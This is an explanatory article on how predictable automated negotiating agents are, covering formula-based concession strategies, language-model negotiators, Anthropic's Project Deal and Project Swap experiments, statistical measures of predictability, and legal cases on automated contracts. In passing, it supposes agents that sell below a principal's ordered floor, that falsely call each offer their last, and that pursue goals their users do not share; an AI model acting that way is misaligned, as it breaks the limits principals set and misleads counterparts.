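# Predictable behaviour in negotiating agents

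## How automated negotiators work

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software, called a negotiating agent, makes, answers and accepts offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other party, called its counterpart, may be a person or another agent. Computer scientists were already building negotiating agents in the 1990s, as programs that followed written formulas. Many newer agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and negotiate in ordinary prose. The way these models work makes their offers much harder to predict than those of the older programs.

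### The parts of a negotiation

Suppose a seller will not accept less than 60 for a good, and a buyer will not pay more than 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept rather than walk away. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal. The gap of 40 is the surplus, the total gain from trading, and the parties bargain over how to divide it. At a price of 80, each gains 20; at 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5. Normally each side knows only its own reservation price, so neither can tell how large the surplus is, or even whether there is one. If the buyer's limit were 55, no price would be acceptable to both, but they could still exchange offers until the deadline.

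The protocol is the set of rules for who may make which move and when the negotiation ends. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) adopts an alternating-offers protocol, in which two agents take turns proposing terms until one accepts, one quits or time runs out. An offer binds the agent that made it until a counter-offer arrives. Some other protocols make honesty an agent's best choice, but alternating offers come closest to how people haggle.

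An agent also needs preferences, meaning a way to rank possible deals. This is trivial if price is the only issue, but most contracts have several. For these, Faratin and colleagues adopted a method from the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa, which scores each issue between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. Say a buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price, scored from 1 at a price of 50 down to 0 at 100, and 0.3 on delivery, scored from 1 for ten days down to 0 for thirty. A price of 80 with delivery in ten days then scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. A price of 70 with delivery in thirty days scores only 0.42, so this buyer would rather pay more and have the goods sooner.

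An agent's policy is the rule, written or learned, that sets its next move based on what it has seen so far. In the example, the protocol permits the buyer to open at 50, 70 or 99, and the policy determines which.

### Agents that follow a formula

Faratin and his co-authors developed their model while building agents to prepare British Telecom's quotations for customers who wanted a network. Separate agents represented the sales, design, legal and surveying departments and the outside firms that checked customers' credit. They bargained over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. Time was short in this setting, so the best-known part of the model is a concession strategy, which sets how fast an agent gives ground as its deadline nears.

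Write T for the deadline and t for the present round. The share of its range that the agent has conceded by round t is

(t/T)^(1/β)

where the range runs from the agent's opening offer to its reservation price, and β is a positive number that the designer sets. (The original has a further constant for where the agent opens. It drops out once the range starts from the opening offer.) At t = 0 the share is 0 and the agent stands at its opening offer. At t = T the share is 1 and the agent offers its reservation price, whatever β is, so β affects only the path in between.

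Suppose a buyer has a limit of 100, an opening offer of 50 and ten rounds to negotiate. The range is 50 wide, so the offer at round t is 50 + 50 × (t/10)^(1/β). Halfway through, at round 5, a buyer with β = 1 has conceded half the range and offers 75. With β = 0.2, the exponent is 5, so the buyer has conceded about 3.1% of the range and offers about 51.6. With β = 5, the exponent is 0.2, so the buyer has conceded about 87% of the range and offers about 93.5.

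| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 55 | 81.5 |
| 3 | 50.1 | 65 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 75 | 93.5 |
| 7 | 58.4 | 85 | 96.6 |
| 9 | 79.5 | 95 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent with β below 1, which holds out and then gives way at the end, is called a "Boulware" agent, and one with β above 1 is called a "Conceder".

The agent also needs a rule for when to accept an offer. It compares the offer it has received with the counter-offer it is about to send, and accepts if the first scores at least as well as the second. This is enough to work out a whole negotiation by hand. Suppose the buyer moves first in each round, and the seller opens at 110 and comes down by 5 a round to reach 60 at the deadline. The buyer with β = 1 buys at 80 in round 6. The buyer with β = 5 buys in round 4, at about 91.6. The buyer with β = 0.2 waits until round 9 and pays 70. Waiting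 gets this buyer a lower price because the seller keeps coming down whatever the buyer does. If the seller also has β = 0.2, both barely change their offers for most of the negotiation and settle only in the last round, at about 80.5.

Anyone who knows the opening offer, the reservation price, the deadline and β can compute every offer the buyer will make before it makes the first, without running any software. A written policy also makes it possible to prove how some negotiations will end. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, showed that two agents of this type always reach a deal on a single issue if they share a deadline and their acceptable ranges overlap. This is because each agent offers its reservation price at the deadline. The buyer's is above the seller's, so one of them must find the other's offer acceptable.

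Rule-based agents can be less transparent than this. Some formulas in the same model replace the clock with another resource, such as the number of suppliers the agent is already talking to, so that an agent with more alternatives concedes less. Others imitate the counterpart's concessions. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a client raises its bid from £10 to £12 and the server matches the £2 by lowering its price from £25 to £23. Forecasting an imitator therefore requires forecasting its counterpart as well, and a deal is no longer guaranteed, since two imitators with no time limit might go on forever. One variant adds a random amount to each imitated step to keep the agents from getting stuck. Designers can also blend several formulas and shift the weights during the negotiation, so that the agent holds firm early and concedes fast near the end, but this makes its offers laborious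 to calculate. Still, the code contains the whole policy, including the size of the random step, and a patient reader could work through it.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. By itself it has no clock and cannot send messages or sign contracts. To turn it into a negotiator, a developer builds a scaffold around it, consisting of prompts that state the task, control code that passes messages back and forth, and fallback rules for when something goes wrong.

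Suppose the buyer has the same limit of 100 and the same ten rounds, but uses this kind of agent. The seller writes that they would accept 95 if the buyer pays within ten days, and adds that another person is coming to see the goods that afternoon.

The control code adds the message to the transcript, puts the principal's instructions and the round number at the start, and sends the whole text to the model. The developer has already decided whether those instructions include the true limit of 100 or whether only the code stores it.

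Next, the language model has to interpret the message. It must judge whether 95 is a firm offer or an invitation to negotiate, whether the rival buyer exists, and whether early payment would be a real cost to the principal or an inexpensive favour. The time-dependent formula does not need this step because its only input is the time, so a remark about a rival buyer cannot change its next offer. The language model receives that remark as part of its input.

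Suppose the model replies that payment within ten days is fine and proposes 80. In that one message, it has chosen the price, the payment term, the tone and how much to disclose about the buyer's position. The code then extracts the price, checks it against the limit and sends the message. If the model had proposed 105, the code could have blocked the message and asked for another. After a second failure, a fallback rule might have sent a stock reply. A check on the price would not catch a sentence that reveals the buyer's budget is much higher.

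The seller suggests splitting the difference at 87.50. The model writes an acceptance, the code confirms that 87.50 is below 100, and the deal is done. The code would also have allowed the agent to hold out for 84. Unless the prompt covered the case, the decision came from the model, and its developers wrote no rule for it. The model is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training. There is no known way to work out the offer at round 5 from those numbers, as one can from β, so in practice one has to run the agent to find out what it would do.

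The prompt is the part of such an agent that most resembles a written policy, but it leaves most of the bargaining unspecified. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), described entries to a competition in which MIT researchers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. The designer of one successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructed it to build rapport first and then claim value using what it had learned by listening. These instructions contain no opening offer, rate of concession or rule for when to accept, so the model had to supply them.

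Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* provides some evidence on how much the model contributes. It reports an experiment, published in September 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, in which 201 of the company's employees swapped books through agents. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone left with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. However, on a score of how well each person's book matched their preferences, ruthless agents came out only 0.02 ahead, while agents running on Opus, a larger Claude model, beat those on the smaller Haiku by 0.12. The scores measure the outcomes of the swaps rather than the offers agents made, and they come from one company's staff and from preference rankings that Claude itself drew up. Still, they suggest that someone who had read every prompt in that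 market, but did not know which model each agent used, would have missed the larger influence on the outcomes.

### Who uses them

Automated negotiators are now used mainly in procurement, where large firms buy from more suppliers than their staff can talk to. Walmart has over 100,000 suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues), which Walmart managers helped write, reports that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated, because hiring buyers to do it would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, starting with those that sold it goods for its own use, such as shopping carts. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin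 items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement. In July 2026, PYMNTS listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the firms using AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms.

It is less clear how well the agents perform, since most of the figures come from the company that sells them. Pactum (2026) claims more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals* relayed Pactum's early results at Walmart, where it reached agreements with 68% of the suppliers it approached, with average savings of 3%.

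Some of these commercial systems do not leave the bargaining to a language model. According to an IEEE Spectrum passage that Human Progress reposted in *contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, Pactum's models gather information and identify vendors but do not draft new clauses. The chatbot then sends the supplier perhaps three sets of terms, within parameters set by the client, and the supplier says yes or no. If the terms fall inside the target range, the purchase goes ahead. Otherwise, the negotiation continues. Mary Lacity, who has studied the Walmart deployment, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that ChatGPT's outputs were unpredictable, whereas Pactum's system "will not generate options beyond what the buyer deems acceptable". Her claim concerns the limits on what the agent may propose, not which of the permitted options a given supplier will see.

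Such agents are still mostly an experiment for private individuals. Anthropic has tried them with its own staff, in the book swap and in Project Deal, an earlier market for second-hand goods. In October 2026, NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while honouring fair outcomes, and was considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance during a negotiation.

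## What it means for a negotiator to be predictable

Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information, can forecast a stated aspect of an agent's behaviour. A claim that an agent is predictable has to specify all three, because the same agent can be easy to forecast in one case and practically impossible in another. For example, Mary Lacity's claim that Pactum's system stays within what the buyer deems acceptable forecasts only a limit, which is useful to Walmart, the buyer that set it, but of little use to a supplier who wants to know what terms to expect.

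### Who forecasts what, and from what

For the seller with a reservation price of 60, the principal can read the agent's prompt and code, knows the limit, and keeps records of past sales. The buyer sees only the agent's messages and perhaps remembers a few earlier deals. An outside auditor, such as one working for a marketplace, might run the agent hundreds of times on invented buyers without seeing a real sale.

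In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) had a program forecast a bargaining agent's decisions from the position of its counterpart. The program received the public state of the game, the offers and messages so far, and up to sixteen complete games the same agent had played before. It never saw the agent's prompt or code, or any valuation the game kept private. It had to forecast whether the agent would accept the current offer and, as a separate task, what the agent would offer next.

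Forecasting the next move is a different problem from forecasting the final price. The formula-following buyer with β = 0.2, which holds out until the end, starts with offers of 50.0, 50.0 and 50.1, so a seller can guess the fourth to within a point. But the seller can learn almost nothing from these offers about where the buyer will finish, because with a limit of 200 instead of 100, the same formula would have produced 50.4 in round 3. The buyer's principal does not have this problem because they know the limit.

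An agent's results can also be easier to forecast than its moves. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* imagines a weak chess player trying to guess the moves in a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess whatever looks best to a weak player, so the guess is the same for both, but it is still sensible to expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a principal with a very capable agent may have no idea what it will write next but good reason to expect a high price.

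Agents that do office work show a similar split. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six language models ten times each on nineteen tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. From one run to the next, the agents mostly called the same software tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). The details they entered, such as dates and search terms, were less similar, at 0.69, and their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. None of the tasks was a negotiation, but the results show that an agent can be fairly predictable in its procedure and unpredictable in its wording.

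*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the definition into mathematical form. Let V be the quantity to forecast, H the information the observer has, and F the set of forecasting methods the observer can afford. Let S be a penalty for bad forecasts, chosen so that an honest probability is the best one to give. The agent's unpredictability to that observer is

min over f in F of E[S(f(H), V)]

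which is the average penalty that the best affordable method still incurs. In the original, V is a measure of success such as safety or correctness, but a price or a breach of a limit fits just as well. One consequence is that an agent can become more predictable without any change to its code, because a counterpart has obtained more computing power or a longer record of past deals.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly. It calls an agent predictable if the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will succeed, so that it gets about 80% of tasks right when it claims 80% confidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, uses the same definition. This is one case of the broader definition, in which a user forecasts success from the agent's report on itself. It is little help to a buyer, because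 a seller's agent is unlikely to reveal how confident it is of getting 95.

### Four agents

Suppose four agents sell for the same principal, whose reservation price is 60, to buyers with a limit of 100.

- A always settles at 80.
- B settles at 60 or at 100, with equal chance.
- C settles at 80 if the buyer's first message begins with "Hello" and at 95 if it begins with "Good morning".
- D settles at any whole price from 60 to 100, all equally likely, and its scaffold blocks anything lower.

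A, B and D all average 80, so a report of average prices would not distinguish them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the same problem with six imaginary self-driving systems that each score 62.5% on average. One does badly on winding roads, so its passengers can look at a map and decide whether to set off. Others do badly without any pattern that a simple forecasting method could find.

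Entropy measures how widely an agent's outcomes spread. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need to ask, on average, to learn the outcome. It is 0 for A and 1 for B. For C it is 0 if the observer knows the greeting and 1 if not, assuming that buyers use both greetings equally often. For D it is log₂ 41, or about 5.4.

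Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are. An agent that settled at 79 or 81 would have the same entropy as B, though few principals would mind which of the two they got. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does take distance into account. B's variance is 400 (a standard deviation of 20) and D's is 140 (a standard deviation of about 11.8), so D is more predictable than B by variance, even though it is less predictable by entropy.

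Variance can also be split by its source. The law of total variance states that

Var(price) = E[Var(price | context)] + Var(E[price | context])

where the context is the buyer's greeting. The first term is the average variation within one context, and the second is the variation between the averages of different contexts. B's whole variance of 400 lies within a context, since its price varies even when the greeting stays the same. C has no variation within a context. Its averages are 80 and 95, each 7.5 away from the overall mean of 87.5, so its variance is 7.5² = 56.25, all of it between contexts.

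| Agent | Mean price | Entropy, greeting unknown (bits) | Variance within a greeting | Variance between greetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 400 | 0 |
| C | 87.5 | 1 | 0 | 56.25 |
| D | 80 | 5.4 | 140 | 0 |

This split matters for testing because someone who sends C the same "Hello" message 500 times will see 500 sales at 80 and wrongly conclude that it is as steady as A. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, acknowledges that repeating one prompt averages out a model's random choice of words, but only varied prompts can reveal its sensitivity to phrasing.

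The opposite mistake is to try each greeting once. With B, half of all such tests would produce two different prices, and the tester might attribute the difference to the greeting. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Brittlebench*, which applies the law of total variance to language models' answers on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. They found that typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and other changes that left the question intact could account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. Because they ran each version only once, they treat this estimate as an upper bound that may include run-to-run noise. Separating the effect of wording from that noise requires testing several wordings and running each one several times.

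Anyone who knows A's record with these buyers can plan on 80. B might suit a principal with many sales, since the average over a thousand sales will almost certainly fall between 78 and 82, but someone selling a single car through B has an even chance of gaining nothing. C is awkward for its principal because the buyer writes the greeting. A buyer who has spotted the pattern can count on paying 80, and a principal who budgeted for the average of 87.50 will fall short. With D, the principal knows the lowest price a sale can bring, and an auditor who has checked the blocking code can confirm it, but neither can predict what D will charge a buyer.

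In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. By these definitions, D is weakly predictable and A is strongly predictable, at least with familiar buyers.

However, the definitions given by Bellot and his co-authors concern agents in a new situation, where A's record may not be enough to predict what it will do. Their example is a medical system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Doctors then use it on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Bellot and his co-authors construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far but favour different treatments for these patients, so we cannot tell from the system's past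 behaviour which treatment it will choose. Similarly, a thousand sales by A at 80 are consistent with aiming for the middle of the bargaining range and also with refusing anything under 80. If a buyer's limit were 70, the first policy would sell for about 65 and the second would not sell. D's floor of 60 would still hold, because the evidence for it comes from the code.

### Scoring a forecast

Entropy and variance describe an agent's outcomes. To measure how well a particular observer can forecast those outcomes, one must compare the observer's forecasts with what the agent did. Shapira and colleagues use one score for forecasts of acceptances and another for forecasts of offers.

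For acceptances, the score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted offer had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose a buyer puts the chances of acceptance for four offers at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent accepts those rated 0.9 and 0.6. The forecasts correctly rank three of the four possible pairs of an accepted and a rejected offer, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

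The AUC depends only on the ranking of the forecasts. Dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75, though the buyer would then give a 9% chance to an offer that the agent accepted. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, which penalises forecasts that are far from the result. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower is better. The original forecasts score 0.175 and the reduced ones about 0.43.

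For offers, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is an actual offer, ŷᵢ the forecast and ȳ the average of the actual offers. It compares the forecaster's errors with those of someone who gives the average every time. Say an agent's offers are 90, 80 and 70. Forecasts of 88, 80 and 72 have an R² of 0.96, and answering 80 each time has an R² of 0. Forecasts of 70, 80 and 90, which get the direction wrong, have an R² of −3. Negative values also turn up in practice: in the bargaining games, a large language model that had to forecast offers directly typically did worse than the average would have.

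The R² of predictions of the four agents' prices depends heavily on what the observer knows. For C, it can be 1 for an observer who knows the greeting rule, but no better than 0 in the long run for one who cannot see the greeting. For B and D, no observer can expect an R² above 0 without some clue to the random draw. R² is undefined for A, the most predictable of the four, because A's prices never vary and the formula divides by zero. The typical error in money is therefore worth reporting as well.

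### What predictability is not

Predictability is easy to confuse with several other properties. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists transparency, trustworthiness and consistency among the properties that shape how agents deal with each other, and notes that many of the properties it lists overlap. Predictability is nonetheless distinct from each of these three.

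A deterministic agent makes the same move whenever its input is exactly the same. C is deterministic, but a buyer who has not noticed that the price depends on the greeting cannot tell whether it will be 80 or 95. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that an observer with unlimited methods could in principle forecast a deterministic system perfectly, but finding the right method may be intractable.

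A negotiator is consistent if it behaves the same way when a situation recurs or when someone rewords it without changing the stakes. Once the buyer learns C's greeting rule, the buyer can easily forecast every price, but C remains just as inconsistent.

An agent is transparent, in the ordinary sense, if outsiders can see how it works. A language model whose developer had published its weights and prompt would be transparent but still hard to predict. Agent A could run on secret code, and its regular buyers would still know to expect 80.

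Predictability is also different from obedience to instructions. An agent told to get the best price it can may be obeying whether it settles at 70 or at 95, so knowing that it obeys isn't enough to predict the price. An agent that always sells at 58 despite orders never to go below 60 is disobedient but perfectly predictable.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a trustworthy agent as one that keeps its commitments even at a cost. An agent that calls every offer its last and then always comes down by another 5 is not trustworthy by this definition, but a buyer who has met it before can predict the next drop and wait for it. Rabanser and colleagues warn principals that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

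### Two hard cases

Even when everyone knows an agent's policy exactly, its next action may be uncertain. Suppose an agent sells at 100 with probability 0.7 and at 60 with probability 0.3, and its developer publishes these odds. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses a biased coin with the same odds to show that even the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, because no one can know the result of the next toss.

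Under the definition, predictability in this case depends on what the observer wants to forecast. The price of the next sale is uncertain, but over a thousand sales the share made at 100 will lie between 67% and 73% about 95% of the time. A principal with that many sales can plan around an average price of 88, and an auditor can check whether the agent keeps to its published odds. Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. If the agent takes its random numbers from a computer program, someone who knows the program's starting value could forecast every sale.

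The other hard case is an agent that always sells at 60. The principal, buyer and auditor can all forecast its price, but the principal never gains anything. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that "a model that always fails is fully predictable" and recommends judging systems on performance and predictability together. Foreseeable failure is still better than unforeseeable failure. If an agent bargains well with patient buyers but gives in to hurried ones, a principal who knows this can send the hurried buyers to a human negotiator.

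Simple behaviour does not guarantee a foreseeable result. If a selling agent asks for 80 every round and accepts nothing less, anyone can forecast its offers after seeing one negotiation. But it can make a sale only if the buyer's limit is at least 80, and that limit is private to the buyer.

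## Why principals need to predict their agents

A principal who lets a negotiating agent make deals has to accept what the agent agrees to. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers et al., 2017) lists users' trust among the three main obstacles to the adoption of such agents. A principal has good reason not to trust an agent whose results it cannot predict.

### The argument from delegation

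Delegating a negotiation gives the agent a choice that the principal would otherwise make. If the seller with a reservation price of 60 meets a buyer with a limit of 100, both would accept any of 41 whole-number prices, and the agent picks one. The seller cannot avoid this with more detailed instructions, because fixing the price in advance would leave nothing to negotiate. Liu (2026) writes in *Faithful Delegates?* that a user hands over the authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome.

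The principal bears the result of the negotiation. If a seller's software agent settles at 61 when it could have had 80, the seller is 19 poorer and the agent is no worse off. This is partly true of human agents too, but a seller can pay them a commission, dismiss them or sue them. Software has no money to lose and no use for a commission. The seller could pay the software's vendor by results, but it is hard to measure how good the results are.

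That leaves the principal with three ways to protect itself. It can set limits, price the risk or intervene, and each works better if the principal can predict what the agent will do.

Principals need to predict their agents, first, to set limits such as a mandate or a spending cap. Suppose a seller has a reservation price of 60 and is deciding whether to forbid sales below 60 or below 75. Four in five buyers would pay up to 100, and the rest only 65. One agent gives in under pressure and always sells at the lowest price it may accept. With the floor at 60 it gains nothing over the reservation price, and with the floor at 75 it gains 15 on four sales out of five, or 12 on average. Another agent always splits the surplus, selling at 80 to the richer buyers and 62.50 to the poorer ones. It gains 16.50 on average with the lower floor, but 16 with the higher one because it can no longer sell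 to the poorer buyers. The better floor therefore depends on which agent the seller has.

To price the risk of using an agent, a principal has to work out how much the agent is worth and how much money to keep in reserve. A seller who needs 75 from a sale to repay a loan can rely on agent A, which always gets 80, but not on agent B, which also averages 80 but sells at either 60 or 100.

Intervening takes attention, and saving attention is much of the reason to delegate. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Suppose one deal in 50 goes wrong and loses 40, and reviewing a deal costs 2. Reviewing all 50 would cost 100 to save 40. If the principal can forecast that the bad deal will be among the five with hurried buyers, it can review only those five for 10.

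A principal can enforce some limits without a forecast. A price floor of 60 rules out a sale at 59 however unpredictably the agent behaves. The principal also doesn't need to predict each offer, since a good forecast of the final price is enough for setting limits, budgeting and deciding when to step in.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unsupervised bargaining by agents over real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each person's answers went into a prompt for their agent, and everyone received a budget of $100. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking their principals for approval.

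Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees learned only after a survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, whose deals they would carry out. Agents in that market made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

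Employees' instructions were a poor guide to how well their agents would do. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for each item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price that buyers paid.

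The agents did respond to people's instructions. One employee asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent sold a toy dog in that persona, gazing wistfully at the sunset. The instruction made the agent's wording more predictable, but not its prices.

This is still fairly weak evidence that instructions don't matter. The employees chose their own instructions, so the aggressive employees may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed. Claude also read the interviews and decided who counted as aggressive. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

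The choice of model had a clearer effect. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the agents chose whom to trade with, so part of the price gap may come from Opus finding keener buyers rather than bargaining better.

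Participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, participants rated the deals made by Opus agents at 4.05 and those by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce.

The totals also give a rough idea of how much an owner could have foreseen. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets, and 161 items sold at least twice. If no item sold twice in the same market, those 161 items account for at most four deals each, or 644 in total, so at least 138 other items sold in only one of the four markets. The owners, goods and instructions were the same each time. The mix of models explains some of this variation, but the owner of one of those 138 items would have been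 unwise to count on selling it.

### Project Swap

The book swap that Clubic reported on, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare the agent's estimate of each person's taste with that person's own ranking.

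The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also concludes that the market fell short mainly because of what the agents did not know about people, rather than how they traded. A principal who assumes that the agent knows their taste will therefore make wrong forecasts even if the agent bargains exactly the same way every time. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

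Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The result of a single market can depend on who happens to meet whom, and repetition averages out that luck. Clubic's figures showed that the model again made more difference than the instructions. Those figures are averages, but each employee received one book from one run, so the spread between runs mattered to them as well.

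In both projects, Anthropic studied its own models with its own staff, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model gets better deals. Other sources offer some support. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer markets and found that some agents overspent, reached a similar conclusion about stronger models. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a stock-trading contest in which models from different companies received identical prompts, yet Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

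Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* tested three Claude models on six kinds of product, giving each model the same list of 20 products and the same short request 50 times per kind. The three models did not all share a favourite in any of the six, but Sonnet 5 chose its favourite 94% of the time on average, Opus 5 89% and Haiku 4.5 67%. This was one person's test and involved no bargaining, but it suggests that a principal who has watched one model for a while could forecast its choices fairly well, and that the forecast might be worthless once the vendor switches to another model.

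### Who pays for an unexpected deal

Principals need to predict their agents partly because they usually cannot cancel a deal they did not expect. A human agent who goes beyond what the principal authorised, or appeared to authorise, generally does not bind the principal and may have to compensate the counterpart. But software is not a legal person and cannot compensate anyone, so the law tends to treat its offers as those of whoever uses it.

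The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes for countries to adopt. Under its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A separate provision prevents the counterpart from relying on an action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the counterpart knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

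If the seller's agent drops a digit and offers the good at 6, a buyer who knows that such goods sell for about 80 should realise something has gone wrong, so the seller probably has a way out. If the agent instead gives in to pressure and sells at 61, the seller may be just as surprised, but the buyer has no reason to suspect an error, and the deal stands. The provision therefore protects principals from blunders that a counterpart can recognise, but not from bad bargaining. It may also do little for a principal whose agent is known to be erratic, because it will be harder to argue that the agent's latest odd offer could not reasonably have been expected. The provision has legal force only in countries that enact it.

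The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm whose program quoted prices on it. In April 2017, a fault left the exchange with almost no orders, so the program had too little data to calculate a price. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for this situation of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. The exchange's software began closing out some customers' positions and bought ether for them at around that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

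Quoine argued that the customers would never knowingly have paid so much and that the contracts were void for mistake. This depended on what B2C2 knew of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic and could only do what its programmer had written it to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The majority did not find that he had set the fallback price believing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, so B2C2 won on the contract. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

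The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Suppose a buyer uses such an agent, and it accepts the mistaken offer of 6. Its developer wrote a prompt about getting a good price but included no rule for suspiciously low offers, and the people who trained the model never thought about this sale. A court looking for what the programmer had in mind would find nothing, so the buyer would keep the bargain however obvious the error was. Principals would then benefit from knowing as little as possible about their own agents.

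Determinism is also the wrong test of whether a developer can predict an agent. A developer can set a language model to choose the likeliest next word every time, which removes the deliberate randomness from its output, and still not know how it will respond to an offer of 6. B2C2's programmer had thought about what should happen when data ran short and had chosen a response, so his state of mind was worth examining. With a learned policy, there may be no one who made such a choice.

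A court could look instead at what the principal had learned from testing the agent, or at any written reasoning in which the agent said the price looked like a mistake. The trial judge in Quoine left open how the law should treat computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. The Model Law's test of what the counterpart should have known is easier to apply to a learned policy, but someone would still have to decide whether a principal knows what its agent has noticed. Anthropic's statement that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet" goes too far, but a principal would be taking a risk by relying on existing law to undo a bad deal.

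### Is a good average enough?

A firm that makes many small deals often cares more about its average price than about predicting each one. When selling, it should usually prefer an agent that averages 85 to one that always gets 80, even if the first occasionally sells at 62. Similarly, Walmart does not need to know what each supplier of shopping carts will agree to, as long as it can rely on the savings across all of them.

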